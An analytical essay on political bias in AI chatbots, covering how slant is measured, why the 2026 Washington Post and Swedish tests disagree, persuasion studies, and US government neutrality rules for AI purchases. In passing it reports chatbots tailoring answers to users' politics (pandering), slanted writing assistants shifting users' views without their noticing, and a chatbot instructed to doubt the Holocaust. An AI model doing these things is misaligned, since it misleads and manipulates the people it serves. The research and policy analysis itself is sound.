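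In the United States, newspapers could be as partisan as they liked, but from 1949 the Fairness Doctrine required licensed radio and television stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* explains that this was partly because broadcast frequencies were scarce, so a free market might not carry every relevant argument. Many people believe the doctrine led stations to avoid controversy altogether. Language models resemble broadcasting in that few companies can afford to train the most capable ones, but adapting an existing model is cheap enough that they also resemble newspapers. In 2023, the researcher David Rozado gave one of OpenAI's models extra training, for less than $300, to make a model he called RightWingGPT.

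The usual objection is that people will choose a model that agrees with them and never hear anything else. The 2026 approval study partly supports this. People scored answers from their own side at about 0.75 and answers from the other side below 0.5, so few would pick the opposing side's chatbot. But they scored the two-sided answer only slightly below their own side's, so if a good balanced model is available, people may not be strongly tempted to leave it. However, they were rating single answers, and a small preference could add up over hundreds of conversations. Chatbot answers are also private, so users don't come across rival answers the way newspaper readers see rival headlines in shops and on other people's tables.

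Openly conservative chatbots have a mixed record. Rozado's RightWingGPT gave right-leaning answers to political tests, which showed that such a chatbot could be built, but he made it as a demonstration, not a product. The social network Gab released a chatbot called Arya in 2024, and *Wired* reported that it had been instructed to doubt the Holocaust and oppose vaccines. Political diversity among chatbots does not excuse such inaccuracy. In 2025 Truth Social, Trump's social network, introduced a search chatbot that ran on technology from the company Perplexity. Reporters found that Truth Social's version drew mostly on conservative outlets but still contradicted Trump on subjects such as tariffs and the 2020 election.

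Many people regard Grok as the alternative to left-leaning models, though Musk does not present it as conservative. In the approval study, where nobody knew which model had written an answer, conservatives scored ordinary answers from Grok and GPT at 0.60 and those from Claude at 0.64. A developer apparently doesn't need to build a conservative model to earn conservative users' trust. The study covered only one version of Grok, however, and Grok may still attract conservatives through its reputation and its owner.

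Stray doesn't object to partisan chatbots, but he doesn't think they remove the need for a neutral default. A company that sells a conservative or socialist model still can't decide in advance what position the model should take on every dispute in every country. The company's politics may determine the answer on taxes, but they won't help much when a user asks who owns Nagorno-Karabakh.

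## How political slant is measured and what the tests find

Two tests in 2026 gave nearly opposite results for OpenAI's models. In June, The Washington Post found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Then Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on Swedish politics for *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. GPT was the most balanced of the six, and Grok was the outlier.

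Researchers measure political slant in four main ways. They give a model a questionnaire, send it matching requests from opposite sides, ask people which way its answers lean, or sort the texts it writes by the side they take. Neutral means something different in each method, so a model can appear neutral by one and slanted by another.

### Questionnaires and forced choices

The simplest method is to have a model fill in a political quiz, as Brookings did with seven chatbots. Each answer earns points, and the total places the model on a scale from left to right. Neutral means the middle of the scale, and the quiz's writers decided where that is. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, such quizzes inevitably have their own calibration biases, and choosing from a fixed list of answers is unlike most of what users ask a model to do.

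Some quizzes also mix politics with facts. PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* describes one in which five models rated ten statements, including the claim that the Earth is 6,000 years old. A model that chose the middle of the scale for that claim would be wrong. Grok 4 answered much as the others did.

A researcher can use the public as the standard instead. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) compared ChatGPT with the average American and found a "concerning misalignment of values". But this standard changes with the electorate. In September 2026, nearly 20 models "voted" in a mock state election for Saxony-Anhalt, Germany (Népszava, *Balra húznak az AI-modellek*, 2026). The Greens came first with 39.5%, and the far-right AfD, which won the real election,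 got no seats. A model that matched the state's voters would have favoured the AfD, and few people would call it neutral.

An average can also make a chatbot's advice look more centrist than it is. In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared several chatbots' voting advice with that of established voting guides. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, reports that the chatbots' top match was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the share was over 80%. If a chatbot sent half its users to each of these parties, its average position would be near the centre, even though none of those users had received centrist advice.

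On October 21, 2026, the research studio Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times per race, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. When they picked a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97.4% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 91.7% of the time, according to Yam News' *AI也有政黨傾向？研究要求選人，GPT與Grok答案分歧* (2026).

Those percentages leave out refusals. Each model gave 1,437 answers, including 313 refusals from GPT and 375 from Grok. With refusals counted, GPT recommended a Democrat in about 75% of its answers, and Grok recommended a Republican in about 66%. The difference is still large, but it depended on the set-up. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once,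 the missing search results may not be the only cause of Grok's extra refusals. Still, Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok drew notably on conservative sources, and that the researchers found extra hidden instructions in some of its requests.

The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, objected that Convovo had tested the API, which software developers use to access a model, and not what people see in ChatGPT. The objection is reasonable, but Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, said he later used simple prompts to get similar recommendations from the apps. A study before Spain's general election also found that chatbots mostly avoided recommending a party, with Grok and ChatGPT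 the most likely to express a preference (Catalan News, *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election*, 2026). Forcing a choice can reveal a leaning that a refusal hides, but it can't measure how much that leaning would affect an answer about, say, how a bill would change hospital funding.

### Matching requests from opposite sides

A tester can ask a model to help both sides of an issue instead of asking for its opinion. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of rent caps and the other for an essay against them. The model counts as neutral if it does both equally well, whatever it would say if the prompt named neither side.

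Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with thousands of prompts covering hundreds of political stances. A language model graded the pairs of answers. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic also looked at how well each model engaged with opposing perspectives and how often it refused to answer.

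Bruinsma and colleagues' data include a similar comparison. In part of their test, they told the models to argue either that a policy was a good idea or that it was a bad one. Grok complied 93.2% of the time when asked to argue in favour and 97.0% when asked to argue against, compared with 83.3% and 98.0% for GPT. Grok was the more symmetrical of the two, yet it was the outlier when the instructions did not name a side. Paired prompts measure whether a model will argue either side when told to, so they can miss a slant that appears when the model is not told which side to take.

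Symmetry also creates false balance when the evidence for one position is much better.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) extends the idea from two sides to five political perspectives. Its test has about 500 prompts, which cover about 100 topics from each perspective. A language model then checks the answers for five faults, and an answer counts as neutral if it has none of them. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* lists the faults as dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, expressing a political opinion of the model's own, covering the sides unequally, and refusing without good reason.

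OpenAI reported that its models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower on bias than GPT-4o and o3. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed political bias. That estimate covers all answers, and most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics. If 1% of all answers concerned politics, the same estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of the political ones.

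### What a developer's own score can show

A developer's score is most useful for comparing versions of a model. If OpenAI tests two models with the same prompts and grader, and the newer one scores better, it has probably improved by OpenAI's standard. A score can also reveal a problem with the developer's own model. Claude scored slightly below two rivals' models on Anthropic's test, which is some evidence that the company did not design the test just to win it.

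But the developer chooses the standard. AINews' *OpenAI reports 30% reduction in political bias with GPT-5* explains that OpenAI paired each prompt with a reference answer that followed its own *Model Spec*. If those rules favour one side on some subject, a model that follows them perfectly will still get an excellent score. Developers also train their models towards the qualities they later test, so a high score shows that the training worked, but not that people outside the company would call the answers fair.

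The score can also depend on which model does the grading. Anthropic's main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the comparison. As a check, the company had GPT-5 grade 250 of the prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Much of what people disagree about is whether such an answer is balanced or evasive.

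These figures are also getting old. They are for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other 2025 models, while Convovo tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7. A 30% improvement in one version may not carry over to the next.

### What readers notice

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (2025), political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models. They showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans, who did not know which model had written which, and collected 180,126 judgements of political slant. By this method, an answer is neutral if readers see no lean in it. Stray's maximum equal approval also relies on readers from both sides, but it measures whether they approve of an answer, not whether they think it leans.

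Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. Readers rated OpenAI's models the most left-leaning, followed by those of Musk's xAI. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which were rated the least slanted. On average, readers could not distinguish Google's and DeepSeek's models from neutral. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Grok was rated the most left-wing of all in a later round, which used models released by late summer 2025.

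One of Alibaba's models, for example, answered that the United States should abolish the death penalty because doing so "promotes fairness" and shows that human life is always valuable. Readers saw the answer as left-leaning. They had good grounds in this case, because the answer didn't mention victims' families or whether the penalty deters murder, which supporters of the death penalty care about.

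Readers could also mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. Westwood and his co-authors reduced this risk by choosing questions about values that facts alone can't settle, and they think it unlikely that readers were objecting to facts. Democrats who called an answer left-leaning were very unlikely to be objecting to evidence against their own side. But the method would work badly on a factual question such as whether vaccines cause autism. Hall acknowledges that what users think is neutral may not be correct, and that neutrality is "not a panacea".

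When the researchers also told the models to be neutral, readers saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. The new answers contained more terms such as "balance", "complex" and "careful consideration". The answers may have been fairer, or readers may have been partly responding to their tone.

### Sorting the text itself

In the fourth method, a person or a program reads the model's answers and records which side they argue for. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), The Washington Post used this method on six models, querying them through their APIs without personalisation and limiting answers to 30 words. An answer counted as left-leaning if it contained only left-leaning arguments, right-leaning if it contained only right-leaning ones, and balanced if it had both.

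GPT-5.5 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once. The model supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer healthcare system, in which the government pays for everyone's care. DeepSeek had the second-highest share of exclusively left-leaning answers, at 70%, although readers had rated its earlier models as near neutral. Even Arya, which Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave exclusively left-leaning arguments half of the time. The Decoder adds that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. On those questions, a model that gives both sides may be offering false balance.

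Bruinsma and colleagues wanted to test models on the kind of help people ask for. They took 97 policy proposals from Swedish voting guides, such as "Sweden should adopt the euro", and added ten topics of their own. They paired each one with 77 writing tasks based on real user requests, including opinion pieces, policy briefs and Instagram captions. Each pairing came in three versions, which gave no verdict on the proposal, called it a good idea or called it a bad idea. That made 24,717 prompts per model.

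Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted each text into one of six groups. These were only for the proposal, mostly for it, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against it, only against it, and refusal. The five groups other than refusal count as 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and a model's position on an issue is the average. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, and refused three times. Its position was therefore

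(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20)/74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored +1.92 and the others averaged +0.79. Grok also argued much more readily that health care and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, and that it should be possible to send children to prison.

Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a model's position can be near zero because it wrote 77 careful two-sided texts or because its fierce texts for and against the proposal cancelled out. They therefore also counted the issues on which at least half of a model's texts fell into the same group. By this count, GPT was mostly neutral on 77 of the 107 issues and Grok on only 9.

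Using a language model to do the sorting is a weakness because it can mislabel texts. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Bruinsma and colleagues gave their model the easier task of deciding whether a text was for or against a stated proposal, but they had not yet finished checking its labels against human ones.

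### Why the two tests disagree

Five model families were in both tests, so their results can be shown side by side. The Post's column shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments. The last two columns show the number of Swedish issues, out of 107, on which at least half of the texts were neutral or argued only for the proposal.

| Models (Post; Swedish test) | Only left-leaning | Mostly neutral | Mostly one-sided in favour |
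|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5; GPT Chat Latest | 80% | 77 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro; the same | 70% | 11 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8; Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 31 | 21 |
| Grok 4.3; the same | 40% | 9 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro; Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 43 | 27 |

The two tests agree more than their headlines suggest. In both, DeepSeek was often one-sided and Gemini was among the more balanced models. Even the results for Grok are compatible, because it can be to the right of other models and still lean left on most American questions. The Post found that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still more left-leaning than right-leaning ones. It also found that Grok argued only the right-leaning side on trans rights, and gender was one of the subjects on which Grok stood out in the Swedish test. The tests do conflict on GPT, which was the most one-sided model in one and the least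 one-sided in the other.

Different model versions may be part of the reason. Both teams tested Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the Post tested GPT-5.5, while Bruinsma and colleagues tested GPT Chat Latest, a name that can refer to different models over time. Developers may also change how they tune a model for conversation without announcing it. Fortune reported that MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day during the 2024 campaign, and that the answers shifted over time.

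The format probably matters more. Bruinsma and colleagues allowed each answer 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, while the Post allowed 30 words. Suppose a model tends to give 70% of its space to arguments against the death penalty and 30% to arguments for it. In a 700-word essay, the arguments for it get 210 words, enough for the main points. In a 30-word answer they get nine, and the model may well leave them out. The essay then counts as two-sided and the short answer as one-sided, though the model's leaning is the same.

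But the word limit can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words nearly every time. Stray and colleagues' approval study also found that conservatives liked the ordinary answers of an earlier model, GPT 5.4, less than liberals did. So the Post's limit may mostly have exaggerated a real leaning.

The wording of the Swedish prompts favoured agreement. Even the study's example of a neutral prompt, a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", invites an argument in favour. No model argued mostly against any of the 107 issues, though the list included both "Lower taxes" and "The rich should pay more tax". Some of Grok's one-sidedness may therefore come from following the wording, while GPT more often added the other side without being asked. But the wording can't explain Grok's answers on gender, where it took the conservative side both on adding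 a third legal gender, which it opposed, and on repealing the existing law, which it supported.

The political middle also differs between Sweden and the United States, and the language of the question can change the answer. Notes from Poland describes research by Christina Walker and Joan Timoneda, who found that ChatGPT's answers on abortion differed between Polish and Swedish, probably because the Polish and Swedish texts it learned from reflect different public attitudes. These differences can't fully explain the conflicting results for GPT, since it scored better on both tests for giving two sides, which counts as balance in either country.

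The claim that the models sit in the middle of Swedish politics depends more on the country. All six were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party, with Grok practically as close to the centre-right Moderates, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. "It is not possible to say that the models support any party," Bruinsma said in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) also placed popular models at or left of the centre in a Danish candidate test.

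The scoring rule is another reason to doubt that claim. Every party's position on an issue is −2, −1, 1 or 2, because the voting guides have no neutral option. A model that wrote only neutral texts would score 0 on everything. It would be 1 away from a party that always answered "agree" or "disagree", and 2 away from a party that always answered "completely agree" or "completely disagree", even if both parties took the same sides. Neutral models therefore score as closer to parties that answer mildly. GPT, the model this affects most, was between 1.52 and 1.78 away from every party in parliament.

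The two tests also counted different things as slant. The Post sorted arguments into left and right, while Bruinsma and colleagues sorted texts into for and against. A model that argued for every Swedish proposal would look extremely one-sided in the Swedish test, even if it had no consistent politics. A model that gave two sides on most subjects but only the left-leaning side on the rest would look fairly balanced in the Swedish test and slanted in the Post's.

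The best guess is that GPT leans left on American questions when it has to be brief, and usually gives both sides when it has room. Someone could easily check this by asking one version of GPT the Post's questions twice, once with a 30-word limit and once with a 300-word limit. Until then, the Post's 80% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT writes one-sided essays, and the Swedish result is a poor guide to how it answers quick questions from Americans.

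All these tests use single prompts, so they also miss slant that develops over a conversation. A model could pass every one and still tell a conservative and a liberal different things by the tenth message. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit that tested whether ChatGPT and Grok adapted what they said to users' politics, by having them talk to language models posing as users with different views.

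### Whether slant changes anyone's views

Language models can change people's political views when someone sets them up to do so. In experiments during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, researchers told chatbots to argue for a candidate, and the conversations influenced voters' attitudes and intentions (Nature Asia, *Chatbots may influence voting intentions*, 2025). Bruinsma and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2026 in which writing assistants with a built-in bias shifted users' opinions, sometimes without the users noticing. This seems especially relevant to essays and opinion pieces, since people may come to believe what they have just presented as their own view.

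Those experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots because the researchers made the models take a side. The experiment that Stray cites, which found a shift of up to two points towards Joe Biden, is closer to normal use because nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. But participants only reported how they intended to vote, and that intention may fade before election day.

Britain's AI Security Institute studied how chatbots affected voters and concluded that widespread concerns about elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". It did not find that models were driving belief in misinformation. But the study tested people from one country during one election, in short sessions with a handful of models. The institute also warns that models are becoming more persuasive.

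Slanted models can also push people towards the centre. A Financial Times analysis, quoted in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, found that Grok nudged people towards the centre-right on average, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. All four moved people at both extremes towards more moderate positions. A committed socialist might move slightly right after talking to a model that most Americans would call left-leaning. That is a benefit only if the moderate position is the better one, which it isn't always.

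The total effect also depends on how many people ask chatbots about elections. Only 8% of Americans said they used chatbots for election information in 2026, according to a Pew survey that Сизов cites. If a chatbot moved each of those people by two points in the same direction, one candidate's share of the whole vote would rise by 0.16 points. The effect would probably be smaller, because people use different chatbots, some of which lean the other way. If half of all voters asked the same chatbot, the same two-point effect would raise that share by one point, enough to decide a close election.

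## Neutrality as a condition of government purchase

An AI developer can now lose a US government contract because of its model's political slant, even though researchers don't agree on how to measure slant. On July 23, 2025, about two weeks after Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which restricts which language models federal agencies may buy. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, so it binds the agencies and affects companies only through the contracts they sign.

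Trump gave his reasons at the start of the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). He called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that developers build into AI. His first example was a model that changed the race or sex of the pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, which matches what Google's Gemini did in 2024. Another model, he wrote, had told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. He thought the government should hesitate to regulate what companies sell to the public but had a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda.

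### What the order bars and what it allows

Agencies may buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Truth-seeking here means accuracy, not Musk's idea of an AI whose final goal is to discover the truth.

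The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must also not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user has asked for those judgments or they are "readily accessible" to that user.

This part of the order covers only what developers encode "intentionally", so it permits a lot of bias. A model can lean left because its training data contains more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, and a developer who never noticed has not encoded that lean intentionally. This part of the order therefore requires what Rawls calls neutrality of aim, which is the easiest kind to achieve. It also treats correcting a bias more harshly than neglecting it. Suppose a developer finds that its model nearly always makes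 engineers men and nurses women in the stories it writes, and trains it to vary the characters' genders. That is a deliberate choice, unlike leaving the stories alone, and Trump's description of DEI includes manipulating "racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

The exception for accessible judgments lets vendors comply by disclosing them. A vendor could instruct its model to favour free trade whenever someone asks about tariffs, and publish the instruction. The judgment would be deliberate and political, but users could look it up. Trump told his budget office to let vendors meet the second principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations, so companies that already publish their rules, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, can cite them in their defence. An agency could still object that a model which openly favours free trade is not a nonpartisan tool. The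 order leaves unclear which part of the principle would prevail, and whether a judgment is "readily accessible" when it sits in a long document that hardly any user will open.

The description of DEI causes a different problem because it covers both distorting facts about race or sex, which almost everyone opposes, and "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are partly subjects of research. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago made-up CVs with typically white or typically black names. The CVs with white names got about 50% more calls. If an official asks whether employers discriminate, the first principle requires the model to mention evidence like this, but a hostile reader could say that the answer breaks the second.

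### The budget office's memo

Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, issued instructions for carrying out the order on December 11, 2025, in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04). Vought (2025) repeated the two principles almost word for word, but he ended the first part of the second principle at "ideological dogmas" and left out the order's example, DEI. Read alone, his version applies equally to socialist, nationalist and religious dogmas. But he could not amend the president's order, so the example remains in force there.

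The memo covers every language model an agency buys, whatever its use, except those in national security systems, such as systems for intelligence and military command. Vought still encourages agencies to apply the principles to those systems where feasible. Agencies also don't have to apply the memo to models they get under a free, open-source licence, but they should check these models before use.

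A vendor must always supply four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the model
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Large developers publish most of this already, and little of it would reveal a political slant. An agency that wants more, for example because the public will use the chatbot, can ask for details including system prompts, the kinds of output that the vendor's filters block, the results of bias tests such as paired prompts, and any changes that another company made to the model. Vendors may also have to list changes they made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include China's content rules and the laws of California or Colorado.

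Vought set no passing score for any of these tests. An agency that relied on The Washington Post's results would have doubts about OpenAI's models, while one that relied on the Swedish study would prefer them to their rivals. Vendors can choose which evaluations to run and have every reason to submit the flattering ones. Not setting a passing score also has an advantage, because any fixed score would make one contestable test the official definition of neutrality.

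The penalties are more definite. Vought told agencies to make the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The order gives the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, and if the contract is then terminated, the vendor must pay to remove the model. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor who knowingly lies about something material to get paid can owe three times the government's loss. A vendor therefore risks that liability if it certifies that its model is neutral when it knows the model is slanted.

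Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires in December 2027, two years after its date, unless the budget director extends it. The order has no expiry date, so its principles would outlast the instructions for applying them.

### How agencies rewrote the principles

Agencies have written the same two principles into quite different contracts. The strictest wording is in the Department of Energy's acquisition letter of May 8, 2026, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). Under its contract clause, a system may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. A slant no longer has to be intentional to breach the clause, and publishing it does not excuse it. The only exception is when a user explicitly requests a particular perspective. This standard is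 close to Patten's neutrality of treatment, because it is based on comparing how the model handles each side.

Department of Energy contractors must test for bias, with paired prompts where feasible, and check every year that the system still complies. If the department finds a serious breach, it gives written notice and a deadline for fixing it. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system and record the failure in the company's performance history. The clause also applies to subcontractors at every level. It excludes the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories, because officials had not worked out how to apply the policy to research.

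A ban on disadvantaging any viewpoint, taken literally, conflicts with accuracy. If someone asks the department's chatbot whether human activity is warming the climate, a truthful answer disadvantages the view that it isn't. A sensible official would take "viewpoint" to mean a view on a question that evidence can't settle. The official would then have to decide which questions those are, which is the value choice that critics of neutrality point to.

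The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many other agencies buy from, began with strict language and later softened it. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March, named DEI again and left out the exception for judgments that users can see. Under this draft, the government could test a system at any time with its own benchmarks and never reveal them.

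The June draft dropped DEI. It also required written notice before termination and an explanation of what the vendor had done wrong, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the draft was stricter in one respect, since it required vendors to be neutral rather than only to make "commercial efforts" to be.

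GSA removed most of this in the final clause, which took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the ban on partisan judgments is gone. Vendors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time. If GSA terminates a contract for cause, the vendor pays at most 25% of the value of the affected order toward removal costs, which would be $500,000 on a $2 million order.

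| Document | Names DEI | Rule on neutrality | Judgments that users can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Yes | No intentional partisan or ideological judgments | Allowed |
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | No | The same | Allowed |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes | The same | No exception |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No | No systematic favour to any viewpoint, whether intended or not | Allowed only if the user asks for a perspective |
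| GSA final clause, October 2026 | No | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity | The ban itself is gone |

*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's contracting policy chief, sent out three templates on October 20, 2026. Officials use one to choose how much a vendor must disclose, one to request the documents, and one to write the principles into the contract. Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk.

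Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told the military not to use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objective answers. Mark Dalton, who directs technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replied in its *Tech leader* that defining and measuring objectivity is "far more complex than this directive suggests". He asked what objectivity would mean for a model that assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets. Honest analysts can interpret the same troop movements differently without being partisan.

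### The case for a neutrality clause

Taxpayers of every party pay for the government's software. An official who answers the public's questions about benefits may not campaign for a candidate while doing so, and it would be odd to let a chatbot in the same job do it. Patten's duty of fairness also applies more clearly to the government than to private companies, and a citizen who dislikes the tax agency's chatbot can't switch to another agency.

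The order also leaves companies free to sell whatever they like to everyone else. A firm with a socialist or conservative chatbot loses only the government's business, though the government is a very large customer. Vought and the Energy Department both justify the principles on grounds of public trust. That concern has a basis, since telling models to be neutral made Republicans in a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall somewhat keener to use them.

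Disclosure is probably the most useful part. Fisher and colleagues complained that companies seldom tell users which way their models lean. If agencies ask for bias tests and system prompts often enough, vendors will get used to producing them, and some may publish them. Even opponents of the wording want some testing. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

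### The objections

Four civil liberties groups, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026), criticised GSA's March draft in a joint letter. They argued that it left terms such as "objectivity" undefined and that nobody can define or measure ideological neutrality technically. They also said the draft contradicted itself by demanding neutrality while listing a viewpoint that the government disfavours.

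The order and the March draft do contain the contradiction, but the memo, the Energy Department's clause and GSA's later versions don't, because they leave out DEI. The claim about measurement is too strong, since the existing tests can detect a large slant even though they give conflicting results for GPT. Raz's point that neutrality comes in degrees also applies to contracts. The test results can justify talking to a vendor, but not ending a contract over a few percentage points.

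Vagueness matters more when the official who interprets the rule also controls the money. McSherry told Will that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people", and she worried that officials might use the label as an excuse to reject a vendor. The wording will also outlast the officials who wrote it, and a later president could keep both principles but name climate scepticism or Christian nationalism as the example of a dogma. Supporters of the rule who would object to that have a reason to want it narrowed now.

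Many vendors object that they cannot meet the clauses' requirements. A company that resells another firm's model cannot retrain it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, wrote that members in this position "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The data company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Vought had anticipated part of the resellers' complaint by telling agencies to take into account how close a vendor is to the original developer.

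The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, raised a related objection to the June draft. It argued that language models produce probable answers and can't be perfectly accurate, so GSA should ask for commercially reasonable efforts (Yam News). If an agency's staff ask a model 10,000 factual questions a day and it is right 99% of the time, it gives 100 wrong answers a day, each of which would breach a rule that simply requires a model to be truthful. GSA largely accepted this argument in its final wording.

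Whether GSA should keep its benchmarks secret is a harder question. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asked GSA to disclose its tests, since a vendor can't fix a fault it can't see. But if GSA published every question, vendors could train their models to pass those questions without removing the slant elsewhere. GSA could publish its method and some sample questions and withhold the rest, as schools do with exams.

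The objection about free speech depends on how far the conditions reach. The government can generally decide what it buys, but American courts limit its power to use money to control what people say elsewhere. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal money to fight HIV. A rule about how a chatbot answers on an agency's website looks like a product specification, but a rule about how a developer trains a model that it also sells to millions of private users looks more like the condition the court rejected.

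The order is somewhere in between, because it refers to how companies developed their models. Vendors can meet some demands with a separate system prompt for government users, which doesn't change the answers anyone else gets. But they are unlikely to pretrain a separate model for the government, so pressure over training data would also affect the version the public uses. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as its developer's speech.

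### Enforcement and lawsuits

The October 2026 reports by Will and Harper describe clauses and templates that officials were still putting into contracts. Neither report describes a vendor losing a contract for breaking the principles. Users can't sue to enforce the order, because Trump wrote that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. Someone who finds an agency's chatbot slanted can report it, but the agency decides what to do.

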